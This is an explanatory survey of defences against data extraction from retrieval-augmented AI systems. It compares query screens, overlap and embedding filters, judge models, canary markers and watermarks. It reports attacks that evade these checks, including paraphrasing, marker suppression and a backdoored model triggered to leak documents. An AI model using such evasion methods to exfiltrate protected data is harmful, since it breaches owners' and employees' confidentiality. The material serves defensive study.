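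With three models, ControlNet was good at ranking unauthorised requests above authorised ones (AUROC 0.909 to 0.915), but its final decisions were only 67.0% to 72.3% accurate. Yao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to similarities between the roles' documents. Poorly placed thresholds may also have contributed, since an AUROC above 0.9 usually allows higher accuracy.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports a related problem with detectors of poisoned documents, which attackers plant in a collection to mislead the model. Among detectors that missed almost no attacks, false positive rates differed by a factor of more than 100. A buyer therefore needs both the miss rate and the false positive rate at the threshold the product uses. The ControlNet paper shows false positive rates only as curves.

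For data exfiltration, ControlNet's AUROC was much higher, at 0.984 to 0.996. This test was easier because its 1,000 generated prompts were based on ten well-known types of attack. When attackers reworded their queries, the AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in every experiment. ControlNet also worked best with the model's earliest layers, which remain closest to the original text. It may therefore depend more on wording than its use of activations suggests.

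The method distinguishes topics, so it is unlikely to separate two doctors who are allowed to see different patients' records. An employee who takes on new duties would ask unusual questions for good reasons, and a new employee would have no history to compare against. The operator also needs access to the model's activations and has to keep examples of what each user or role normally asks, which may be sensitive.

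### Ordinary questions

The question about parental leave that accidentally exposed a colleague's medical leave would probably get past all these screens. It contains no command to copy anything, so LeakGauge has no instruction to react to. It resembles several documents, including the leave policy, the FAQ page and the HR email, so it should pass a minimum similarity threshold without triggering Mirabel or RAG-CT. ControlNet should not flag it either, because employees often ask about leave.

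Better training cannot fully solve this problem, because similarity scores and token probabilities contain no more information about the reader's permissions than the text does. Adding the user's history may help when two people with different jobs ask the same question, but not when an employee asks a normal question and the retriever finds something they should not see.

Deliberate attackers can exploit the same weakness. IKEA relies on ordinary questions, and an employee can do the same without special software. Suppose a sales assistant may look up any one customer's price but may not take the whole price list to a competitor. If the assistant asks about a few customers each day for several months, each question would closely match the earlier ones by ControlNet's measure. A screen that checks one query at a time cannot detect the evidence, which is the range of customers covered over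 time.

Even a screen that stops many queries may protect little of the collection if the attacker can keep trying. In a test by Coşğun and Küpçü, a guard model blocked 40.8% of the attacker's queries to one system, but the attacker recovered 50.7% of the system's documents.

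## Comparing answers with the retrieved documents

An ordinary question can pass every check on the query and still produce an answer that discloses a protected document. Once the model has written the answer, the system has both the answer and the retrieved chunks, so it can compare them before showing the user anything.

The available checks differ in how much an answer can reword the source before they miss the leak. A filter for shared word sequences catches only exact copies, while ROUGE-L can also catch copies with small edits, and embedding similarity can catch a full paraphrase. Filters for personal identifiers detect particular kinds of data, whatever the surrounding words. An operator can also ask a language model whether the answer discloses a protected fact.

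None of these checks can tell who is reading the answer, so each also needs to know which documents the reader may see.

### Shared word sequences

The simplest check looks for a run of consecutive words that appears in both texts. If *Gₙ*(*x*) is the set of all runs of *n* consecutive words in a text *x*, the filter flags an answer *y* for copying a protected passage *s* when

*Gₙ*(*s*) ∩ *Gₙ*(*y*) ≠ ∅.

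With *n* = 8, an answer that reprints the memo's sentence "Ruth Adeyemi's post will close on 30 June" raises an alarm, because the sentence is eight words long. The answer "Ruth is leaving at the end of June" shares no two consecutive words with the memo, so it raises no alarm at any *n* above 1.

A small *n* catches short quotations but also stock phrases, such as "at the end of the". Raising *n* avoids these false alarms but misses a copied sentence. One of LeakDojo's measures counts only runs of at least 50 tokens, which suits bulk copying but not a single confidential clause.

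Software should also normalise both texts before comparing them, for example by removing differences in case and punctuation. Liu and colleagues tested this with attackers who altered the formatting of copied text. A filter that compared the raw text missed 95.7% of the copies from the open model Qwen3-8B and all of those from Phi-4-14B, while one that normalised the text first missed none.

### ROUGE-L, recall and F1

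Researchers developed ROUGE-L to evaluate automatic summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a passage *s* and an answer *y*, with |*s*| and |*y*| as their lengths in words:

- recall is *R* = LCS(*s*, *y*) / |*s*|, the share of the passage that appears in the answer;
- precision is *P* = LCS(*s*, *y*) / |*y*|, the share of the answer that matches the passage.

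Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, give the general formula for combining them, *F* = (1 + *β*²)*RP* / (*R* + *β*²*P*), where a larger *β* gives more weight to recall. The usual choice is *β* = 1, which gives

F1 = 2 LCS(*s*, *y*) / (|*s*| + |*y*|).

The LCS of the memo's sentence and the answer "Ruth is leaving at the end of June" is "Ruth … June". Both texts have eight words, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.25, although the answer discloses almost everything that matters.

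Many filters block an answer if its F1 exceeds 0.5. The next table applies this rule to two answers that copy from the same 100-word chunk.

| Answer | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words, including the whole chunk | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | Passes |
| 60 words, all quoted from the chunk | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Blocked |

The filter blocks the smaller leak and passes the larger one because the 400 other words in the long answer reduce its precision, though they don't protect the chunk. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured leakage in LeakDojo by recall. A recall threshold of 0.5 would catch both answers.

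Recall can also miss a short leak from a long chunk. If the 60 quoted words came from a 1,000-word chunk, recall would be only 0.06, even if they were the one secret clause in a contract. F1 would be 0.11, so it would miss the clause too. To catch such leaks, an operator can add a check for shared word sequences, which doesn't depend on the length of the chunk.

A long answer can also match many common words by chance. Liu and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of how much source content an answer disclosed. One score was the share of the source's words that appeared in the answer, in any order. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.87, but answer length alone had a correlation of 0.84. With length held constant, the score's correlation fell to 0.46. An operator should therefore test a recall threshold on long, legitimate answers as well as short ones.

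The threshold matters less when a model copies whole chunks. In tests with o4-mini and the Enron emails, Zhang and colleagues varied the recall threshold for counting a chunk as leaked. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered measured leakage under the PoR attack only from 74.8% to 68.6%. Under TGTB, leakage fell from 24.8% to 12.0%, which suggests more of those answers contained partial copies.

The rate of false alarms depends on the kind of document. *RAGLeak* (2026), a paper on backdoors in RAG systems, reports ROUGE-L scores for ordinary answers from three models. At most 1% of these answers scored above 0.5 on medical texts and Enron emails, but 40% to 44% did on code, presumably because a programmer who asks for a function usually wants it exactly as written. A threshold that works for an email assistant could flag so many ordinary answers from a coding assistant that it becomes almost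 unusable.

### LeakDojo's output filter

LeakDojo includes a filter of this kind. It calculates the ROUGE-L F1 between the answer and the retrieved chunks, and replaces the answer with a warning if the score exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested it together with their intent check for queries. They used attacks that disguised the request for text as an ordinary task, because the intent check had already stopped most copying by undisguised attacks.

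The table shows cumulative chunk leakage for two such disguises, with DeepSeek-V3 and the FiQA financial collection. The intent check was on throughout.

| Attack | Disguise A, no filter | Disguise A, with filter | Disguise B, no filter | Disguise B, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 50.9% | 22.3% | 59.0% | 25.9% |
| GEN-PIDE | 47.8% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 26.5% |
| PoR | 51.7% | 20.5% | 57.9% | 26.9% |
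| DGEA | 11.3% | 5.2% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| IKEA, steering text only | 25.3% | 12.4% | 52.0% | 30.0% |
| RAG-Thief | 11.5% | 3.2% | 23.1% | 9.0% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the filter removed between 51% and 61% of the leakage. The other two reductions were 42% and 72%. The filter is a useful second layer, but under the strongest attacks more than a fifth of the possible chunks still leaked in close to their original wording.

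The choice of F1 probably explains part of this. The system in the test retrieved five chunks for each query. If an answer reproduces all five and they are equally long, each has a recall of 1.0 but accounts for only a fifth of the answer, so its F1 is 0.33. LeakDojo's leakage measure would count five leaked chunks, while a filter that scored each chunk separately would pass the answer. Replacing F1 with recall would be simple, but the operator would have to check how many more legitimate answers the filter blocked.

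### Copying stopped, facts recovered

Even a perfect filter for copied wording lets paraphrased facts through. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced IKEA, an attack that normally uses only ordinary questions. IKEA remained effective against a defence that blocked answers above a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, because it did not need the original wording. They then built a second RAG system from the collected answers. It performed almost as well as the original on multiple-choice and open questions, so a competitor could have copied much of the collection's value without quoting it.

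Liu and colleagues measured the same gap directly in a controlled experiment. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, under two access policies. For each document, people wrote three questions about facts in it, and the attacker did not see them. A separate set of 64 ordinary questions tested whether the system remained useful.

The main model was Qwen3-8B. Phi-4-14B served as a replication, and Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B as exploratory tests. The retriever returned three documents for each query. Liu and colleagues tested four controls:

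- an access filter that removes documents the reader may not use before the model writes;
- a similarity threshold that drops retrieved documents whose cosine similarity to the query is below 0.5;
- an instruction to summarise the relevant content in the model's own words;
- an eight-word guard that redacts any part of an answer sharing eight consecutive words with a protected source, after normalisation.

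In the hardest test, an automated attacker could send three queries, adapting each one to the text, refusals and redactions it had received so far. The table gives results for the 40 test documents that the retriever found, with 120 hidden facts for each model. "Copied" is the share of documents from which the attacker obtained at least 20 consecutive tokens, including text it had to decode. "Traced" is the share for which a search program, given the answers, ranked the correct source document first.

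| Model and controls | Copied | Facts recovered | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no control | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, eight-word guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, summary and guard | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, access filter and guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, access filter, summary and guard | 0.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no control | 67.5% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
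| Qwen2.5-3B, eight-word guard | 0.0% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, summary and guard | 0.0% | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, access filter and guard | 0.0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, access filter, summary and guard | 0.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

The guard reduced long copying to zero on both models, which was almost guaranteed because a copied passage of that length normally contains several runs of eight words. But the attacker recovered 58 of the 120 facts from Qwen3-8B, compared with 72 with no defense. On both models, the attacker recovered about four-fifths as many facts with the guard as without any defense.

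Answers that can be traced to their source documents are a separate problem for an operator that wants to hide which documents it holds. With Qwen3-8B, the search program identified the source for 42.5% of the tested documents with the guard on, up from 25.0% with it off. This does not show that the guard made tracing easier, because only 40 documents were tested, the confidence intervals overlap, and the rate fell with Qwen2.5-3B.

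A test with one query would have missed almost all of this leakage. On Qwen3-8B with the guard, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two, and 48.3% after three.

The 48.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 36.7% to 60.8%. It may overstate leakage from the collection, because Qwen3-8B could have learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers, and the lower figure may be a better guide for private documents. The 48.3% may also understate leakage, because the scoring looked for exact expected answers and missed many facts that the model had reworded. It found a match in only 51.8% of the responses in which people judged that some content had been recovered.

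Liu and colleagues also asked two people to rate answers without knowing which controls were on. The guard reduced the share of rated answers that disclosed substantial content from 66.7% to 38.9% on Phi-4-14B and from 33.3% to zero on Qwen3-8B. Each figure comes from only 18 answers, but the difference between the models suggests that operators should repeat the test after changing models. Across both models, the raters still found a quarter of the guarded answers close to the source's wording, so light editing can be enough to break up the eight-word runs.

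The other controls had mixed results. In the main planned comparison, on 80 documents, the instruction to summarise changed fact recovery by −0.4 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by 0.0 on Phi-4-14B. The confidence intervals extended about eight points either way, so a modest effect remains possible. The similarity threshold lowered an accuracy score for ordinary answers by 9.1 to 13.3 points. Adding the access filter to the guard reduced fact recovery on both models, which makes sense because a model cannot paraphrase a document it never receives.

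The guard did little harm to ordinary use. In a related test on four models, it redacted something in 7.3% to 16.7% of answers to ordinary questions, but the answers' average F1 against the correct answers fell by no more than 0.011. The guard redacted only the matching words, and Liu and colleagues excluded from the comparison any text the reader was entitled to quote. A filter that blocked the whole answer would have disrupted ordinary use much more.

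### Embedding similarity

To catch a paraphrase, software can compare meanings instead of words. It converts the answer and the source passage into vectors with an embedding model *E*, as a retriever does with queries, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*y*, *s*) = *E*(*y*) · *E*(*s*) / (‖*E*(*y*)‖ ‖*E*(*s*)‖).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means that the texts are closer in meaning.

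In one test, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every document in three collections in advance, so an attacker who extracted text received the paraphrase. They then compared the extracted text with the original documents.

| Collection | ROUGE-L, original text | Cosine, original text | ROUGE-L, paraphrase | Cosine, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.397 | 0.713 |
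| Questions combining several facts | 0.813 | 0.957 | 0.577 | 0.845 |
| Medical conversations | 0.683 | 0.823 | 0.332 | 0.737 |

Paraphrasing lowered the average ROUGE-L score to below 0.5 on two of the three collections, while cosine similarity stayed above 0.7 on all three. An embedding check can therefore detect leaks that a word-overlap filter would miss.

It is much harder to tell from the score how much has leaked. On the general questions, answers containing only a keyword from the source still averaged a cosine similarity of 0.420. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested their own defence, which replaces the retrieved text with a short list of facts relevant to the query. When attackers sought any content they could get, they recovered 21.0% of chunks under this defence, compared with 39.9% from the paraphrased collection, yet the cosine similarity was slightly higher under the defence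 (0.721 compared with 0.707).

The larger problem is that a good answer also resembles its source. Companies use retrieval so that the model will base its answers on their documents, and a correct answer about parental leave should be close in meaning to the leave policy. When Liu and colleagues asked for detailed paraphrases, the answers had an average cosine similarity to their source of 0.794 on Qwen3-8B and 0.882 on Phi-4-14B. Similarity to an unrelated document was lower by 0.704 and 0.760, respectively. The score is therefore good evidence of where an answer came from, but it doesn't show whether the reader should have received it.

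Other researchers use similar scores to find answers that the retrieved documents do not support. *RAGScope* (2026) tests methods for doing this and treats low overlap with the source as a warning sign. ROUGE-L was a strong baseline in those tests and did better than the paper's own detector when the task was to turn structured data into text. If an operator used one ROUGE-L score to check support and detect leaks, the answers rated as best supported would also be the ones most strongly flagged as leaks.

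The solution is to compare answers only with passages that the reader isn't allowed to see. For the question about parental leave, the system could flag an answer that is closer to the HR email about a colleague than to the leave policy or the FAQ page. Even then, an answer with an invented diagnosis might score almost as high as one with the real diagnosis, because the two would differ in only one detail.

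### Filters for personal identifiers and data loss prevention

Filters for personal identifiers mainly use pattern matching, which finds items with a fixed format, and named-entity recognition, in which a trained model finds names and similar items from their context. Comparing these items with the retrieved chunks helps avoid false alarms, because a phone number the user typed in the question has not leaked from the collection.

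Companies already use both techniques in data loss prevention (DLP) tools, which scan emails, uploads and other outgoing data for sensitive content. Desai and colleagues say that traditional DLP tools rely on patterns for structured items, and that commercial products struggle with free-form prompts. They compared several basic filters on two synthetic sets of prompts that employees might send to a language model.

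| Filter | Personal data caught | False alarms | Business secrets caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 66.7% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Named-entity recognition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Keyword list | 40.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Patterns and named entities | 66.7% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 50.0% |

Pattern matching was the best of these filters for personal data, but it missed 20 of the 60 unsafe prompts. None of the filters worked well on business text. The keyword list caught every unsafe prompt but flagged half of the harmless ones. Named-entity recognition flagged no harmless prompts but missed nearly three-quarters of the unsafe ones. Combining patterns with named entities gave the same results as patterns alone.

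These tests are small. Judging by the percentages, the business-text test used only 22 unsafe and 28 harmless prompts, and an assistant's answers may differ from employees' prompts. Desai and colleagues also report 87% recall and fewer than 12% false positives for their full system, SafeGPT, but neither figure appears in their main results table. On personal data, SafeGPT caught 70.0% of unsafe prompts. Removing pattern matching reduced this to 15.0%, while removing the named-entity recogniser or the map of company terms made no difference. Pattern matching is therefore worth having for items with a fixed format, but adding more components doesn't always improve detection.

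Results from RAG systems are also modest. Of the six papers in Liu and colleagues' survey that mainly measured personal identifiers in answers, only three reported a clear improvement, and in two an adaptive attacker recovered protected information. One system that anonymised text dynamically still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. Anonymising names and similar items can also reduce the share of relevant documents retrieved by up to 35%, according to the survey.

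Some DLP rules rely on a document's label, so they do not have to recognise a secret from its wording in unstructured text. They work only if someone has labelled the document correctly and the assistant applies the rule. The rules that failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat were of this type.

### Asking a model which facts an answer discloses

A language model can look for the protected fact itself. Such a check could work as follows:

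1. The operator lists protected facts as short statements, each linked to its source document and to the people who may know it.
2. When the system retrieves a document, it looks up the facts linked to it.
3. A separate model, the judge, reads the answer and decides for each fact whether the answer states it, implies it or does neither.
4. The system raises an alarm if the answer states or implies a fact that the reader may not know.

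For the memo, the protected fact would be that Ruth Adeyemi's post closes on 30 June. The judge should flag "Ruth is leaving at the end of June" even though it would pass a word-overlap filter. It should not flag a faithful answer about the parking policy, which discloses no protected fact. The judge would need a written rule for harder cases, such as an answer that mentions "changes in Ruth's team this summer", which strongly hints at the fact without stating it.

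There is little direct evidence of how well such judges work on RAG answers, but Liu and colleagues' human ratings suggest that the task is well defined. The two raters agreed on 95.3% of decisions about how much content an answer had recovered, compared with 88.0% for how closely it followed the source's wording. The raters found no recovered content in any of the 48 answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong source. An operator can test a judge against human labels like these, and the test should include paraphrases, hints and answers that get the fact wrong.

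Searching for an expected phrase takes less compute than using a judge, and it rarely raised false alarms in the same study. But it found only about half of the disclosures that people found, so it cannot replace a judge when paraphrase is the main concern.

Compiling and maintaining the list of facts is the main practical burden. A contract may contain dozens of terms worth protecting, and the judge checks only for those on the list. A model could draft the list, but someone would need to review it and update it as documents change.

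A judge also adds delay. GPT-4.1 mini took about two seconds per request as a query judge in tests of LeakGauge. An attacker may also be able to mislead the judge, because the answer can repeat instructions hidden in a retrieved document. Ray found that a single misleading passage made most of the tested models miss more violations, and that finding applies here too.

The operator can reduce the cost by running the judge only when the system has retrieved a document containing a fact the reader isn't allowed to know. But if the system can identify such documents during retrieval, it can often keep them out of the prompt.

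## Planting marker strings in retrieved text

An operator can detect copying by adding a meaningless marker, called a canary string, to the retrieved text. No ordinary answer needs the marker, so if it appears in an answer, the model has probably copied the text around it. Unlike a filter that compares answers with their sources, this check doesn't need a threshold for how much resemblance is too much, which is useful because good answers resemble their sources too.

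### Canaries in software security

The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) used the idea against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more input into an area of memory than the area can hold. The surplus overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the return address, where the program continues when the current function ends. An attacker who changes this address can make the program run the attacker's own code.

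StackGuard places a value called the canary word beside the return address. The program never uses this value in normal operation. Before the function returns, added code checks that the value is intact and stops the program if it is not.

The canary works because an overflow writes bytes in sequence, so it can hardly reach the return address without changing the canary first. Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that other faults could alter the address without changing the canary. They chose the canary values at random each time a program started, because an attacker who guessed the value could write it back.

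A language model can skip text as it copies, so it can reproduce a passage without the marker string planted in it. Markers in documents therefore need a second check that canaries in computer memory don't need.

### How CanaryRAG works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, built both checks into a defence called CanaryRAG. It handles each query as follows:

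1. The retriever finds the closest chunks as usual. The stored documents and their vectors stay unchanged.
2. While assembling the prompt, software inserts random strings into the chunks, by default at the start of each sentence.
3. The model answers the query from the marked chunks. No marker should appear in this answer.
4. Software holds the newest part of the answer in a buffer and releases it only after checking it for markers.
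5. In a parallel run, a model receives the same query together with an instruction to reproduce the retrieved text. The markers should appear here, so their absence also raises an alarm.

The fourth step has to allow for markers that are several tokens long. CanaryRAG divides the answer into blocks *B*₁, *B*₂, … that are at least as long as the longest marker, and checks each block together with the one before it:

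*Wᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *Bᵢ*.

It releases *Bᵢ*₋₁ only if *Wᵢ* contains no marker. A marker that starts near the end of one block must finish in the next, so checking the two blocks together finds it. The user sees the text about one block late.

The parallel run is meant to catch users who try to keep the markers out of the answer. It receives the same query, so an instruction that hides the markers in the main answer will probably hide them in the parallel run too. This run needs only one of the retrieved chunks, chosen at random. CanaryRAG usually tolerates one missing marker, because models sometimes skip one by chance.

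*DataSentinel* (2025) had already treated a missing string as a sign of prompt injection. It asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore outside text. If the key is missing from the output, the outside text has probably diverted the model from its task.

The buffer check can stop an answer at the first marker, but the parallel run has to produce some text before anyone can tell that its markers are missing. An operator who shows the main answer in the meantime may disclose part of a document. Waiting for the parallel run would prevent that but make every answer slower.

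### One chunk and five requests

Suppose the memo about Ruth Adeyemi's post has a second sentence. With a marker at the start of each sentence, the chunk in the prompt would read:

> QX7V93KD Ruth Adeyemi's post will close on 30 June. ZT4M61RB HR will tell her on 2 June.

There are two markers, so the parallel run has to produce at least one of them. The table shows the likely outcomes.

| Request | Main answer | Parallel run | Result |
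|---|---|---|---|
| The head of HR asks when the post closes | No marker | Both markers | Released, correctly |
| A colleague demands the retrieved text | Begins with a marker | Both markers | Blocked by the buffer check |
| A colleague demands the text in a disguised form | No recognisable marker | No recognisable marker | Blocked by the parallel run |
| A colleague asks when the post closes | No marker | Both markers | Released, although it is a leak |
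| The head of HR asks for the exact wording | Probably contains a marker | Both markers | Blocked, although it is permitted |

CanaryRAG handles the first three requests correctly and the last two wrongly. It gets the last two wrong because the markers show whether the model is copying, but not whether the reader is allowed to have the information.

### How much the markers stopped

Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three RAG systems, each with 500 chunks and a model of three to eight billion parameters. The collections held medical conversations, Wikipedia passages and biomedical texts. Two adaptive attacks, PoR and RAG-Thief, had up to 1,500 attempts each. The researchers strengthened each attack with ten starting prompts on the right topic. When the attacks ran without these prompts, CanaryRAG reduced recovery to zero on every system.

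The comparison included a reranker, a summariser and RAGFort (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to make a stolen collection less complete. RAGFort rebuilds the search index so that topics lie further apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one topic to the next. A second language model also checks the words the first one proposes and replaces risky ones. RAGFort raises no alarm, so it does not identify the attacker.

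The table shows the share of all chunks that the attacks recovered. A chunk counted as recovered if the output's ROUGE-L score against it exceeded 0.5 and its cosine similarity to the output exceeded 0.85.

| Collection and attack | No defence | Reranker | Summariser | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, PoR | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
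| Wikipedia, PoR | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical, PoR | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Mean, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

CanaryRAG cut recovery by about 96% on average. The low recovery is meaningful because the same attacks recovered between half and nearly all of the chunks from the undefended systems. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a study of a different kind of reconstruction in which the attack barely worked even without a defence, so a low score with the defence showed little about whether the defence worked.

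CanaryRAG's advantage varied. Against RAG-Thief on the Wikipedia passages, the summariser did almost as well, and the reported margins of error overlap.

The remaining leakage roughly matches the detection rate. In a separate test on the medical system, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts. At that rate, about 12 of 1,500 attempts would get through. The two attacks on that system recovered 8 and 12 of the 500 chunks.

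These figures also come from tests in which Xie and colleagues let the attacks continue after each detection, whereas a company could suspend the user after the first few detections.

### Attackers who know about the markers

Xie and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade CanaryRAG. One was meant to keep the markers out of the answer, and the other changed the form of the output to make the markers hard to recognise. Both were also meant to avoid disturbing the parallel run. The table shows the share of attacks detected on the medical system.

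| Attack | Buffer check only | With the parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Suppresses the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Disguises the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The parallel run adds little against ordinary attacks, but CanaryRAG needs it against informed ones. Without it, CanaryRAG missed about half of the attacks that suppressed the markers and three-quarters of those that disguised the output.

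The position of the markers mattered less. Placing them only between chunks lowered detection of adaptive attacks from 94.1% to 88.4%, probably because a user can copy part of a chunk without reaching its edge. With markers at the end of each sentence, detection was 93.0%, but part of a long sentence could appear on the user's screen before its marker arrived.

Some of the disguised attacks asked for a paraphrase or summary, so the 95.6% figure includes some attempts to obtain reworded text. It is not a detection rate for fact-level leaks in general, because the parallel run reacts to instructions that change how the model writes, and an ordinary question contains none.

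### False alarms and cost

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of benign questions, depending on the system. Answer quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, hardly changed. These are very good results, but the ratio of genuine to false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are.

To avoid suspending honest users, Xie and colleagues propose acting only after *k* alarms among a user's last *W* queries. If each harmless query has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of wrongly suspending someone is

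Pr(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σᵢ₌ₖᵂ C(*W*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)^(*W* − *i*).

With *p* at 0.15%, *W* at 100 and *k* at 3, the chance is about 0.05%, or one window in 2,000. If *p* rose to 1% in real use, it would be about 8%, and the operator would have to raise *k* to 6 to return it to about 0.05%.

However, the independence assumption is doubtful. A lawyer who needs the exact wording of contracts will ask for it repeatedly, and each request may set off an alarm for the same reason. That lawyer would be much more likely to cause three false alarms than the formula implies.

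CanaryRAG used 1.90 times the computation of the undefended system, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.80 times for summarising. Most of the extra computation comes from the parallel run, which used a model with seven billion parameters. The main models in the tests were about as small, so the relative increase should be lower for a company whose main model is much larger. The measured delay was negligible because the two runs happen at the same time.

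### Facts, ordinary questions and quotations

CanaryRAG is designed to stop someone from reconstructing a document collection on a large scale. Xie and colleagues state that they do not guarantee the privacy of any individual fact, and they advise companies to keep highly confidential material, such as secret chemical processes, out of RAG systems.

They justify this aim by arguing that asking for one fact at a time is an extremely inefficient way to rebuild a collection, and that paraphrases lose detail and may include things the model made up. This is reasonable for a publisher that sells the wording of its articles, but much weaker where the value lies in the facts. Wang and colleagues showed this by building a substitute system from answers to ordinary questions.

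The test measure has the same limitation, because it counted a complete paraphrase with few shared words as no recovery. An operator who wants to protect facts therefore still needs a judge model or a similar check.

Quotation causes the opposite problem. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate quotations usually come from public material, such as statutes, which needs no protection. But employees often have good reasons to quote their company's private documents. The operator could insert markers only into chunks that the reader may not quote, but would need to know the reader's permissions. For a subscriber who may quote single articles but not copy the archive, the software could instead remove the markers from the answer and count them towards a limit. The tests covered neither arrangement.

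### A later independent test

In October 2026, a different group tested its own implementation of CanaryRAG in the paper *RAGLeak*. In most of these tests, the attacker had supplied the language model and trained it to disclose retrieved documents when a query contained a secret trigger.

CanaryRAG stopped most leaks in which the model copied documents directly, which supports Xie and colleagues' main result. It stopped nearly all paraphrased leaks for some combinations of model and document collection, but let many through for others. It had almost no effect on a model that had learned to disguise its output.

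That last attack lies outside CanaryRAG's original threat model, in which the attacker can only send queries. The failure may occur because the parallel run can use a separate model. If that model has not been tampered with, the trigger has no effect on it and the markers appear as they should. Companies therefore need to check where their models come from, because markers are a poor defence against a tampered model.

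The same tests included a plain ROUGE-L filter, which stopped every leak made by direct copying or paraphrase. This is weak evidence of the filter's quality, because the researchers counted a leak as successful only if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.5, and the filter blocked every answer above that same threshold.

### Decoys that raise an alarm

CanaryRAG's markers are meaningless, but a marker can also look like something worth stealing. Such decoys are called honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces them from fake accounts, files and database records to decoy password hashes that alert a server when a thief uses them.

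*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The software that runs the agent's tools keeps the real credentials, and the model's context contains fake ones. If a fake credential appears in the agent's text, a simple search finds it. The method does not cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool as structured data, which agents commonly do.

Other decoys are files that contact a server when someone opens them outside the company. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), the signal fails if the reader is offline or if a service removes active content from the file, as services that feed documents to language models typically do. A RAG system that stores only the text of its documents would lose the signal for the same reason.

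Operators can also use markers to check whether another defence works. *Mind the Hook* (2026) examined six implementations of privacy defences and found that three changed only the retrieval step. A benchmark could have shown better privacy for these three even though leakage in the answers had not fallen. For one defence that did act on the text, an invented email marker leaked in 53 of 150 trials without the defence and in none of 150 with it.

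### Proving use of a collection afterwards

Watermarks and decoy documents instead help an owner prove that someone else's RAG system contains a stolen collection. CanaryRAG cannot do this, because its markers exist only in the prompt and would be missing from a copy of the stored documents.

To add a word-level watermark, the owner rewrites the documents so that they use words from a secret list slightly more often than usual. The owner then queries the suspected system and tests whether its answers also use those words more often than usual. *Ward* (2024) uses this method, but the signal weakens when the system's model paraphrases the text.

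A fact-level watermark survives rewording because it consists of false claims. An earlier method, RAG-WM, falsely linked real things, such as a drug and a disease it does not treat. Honest users who ask about the drug may then receive the false claim.

*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using decoy documents about things that do not exist, such as an invented drug. Few honest users will ask about the drug, but the owner can ask the suspected system what it does. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also adds invented documents, with a watermark in their wording. The paper calls them "canary documents", although they help prove later that a system used the dataset and do not stop it from answering.

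A system could answer a question about an invented drug correctly by luck, so the owner needs a statistical test. If a system that doesn't use the owner's documents matches a decoy with probability *p*₀, the chance that it matches a given number of decoys by luck is given by the formula for the probability of wrongly suspending a user, with *p*₀ in place of *p*.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often innocent systems produced matches and found rates of at most 1% for their invented decoy facts, but up to 29% for RAG-WM. They therefore set *p*₀ cautiously at 2% and 30%, respectively. An innocent system would then match two out of two decoys with a probability of 0.04%, well below the 1% they required as proof. For RAG-WM the probability is 9%, so the owner would need at least four matches.

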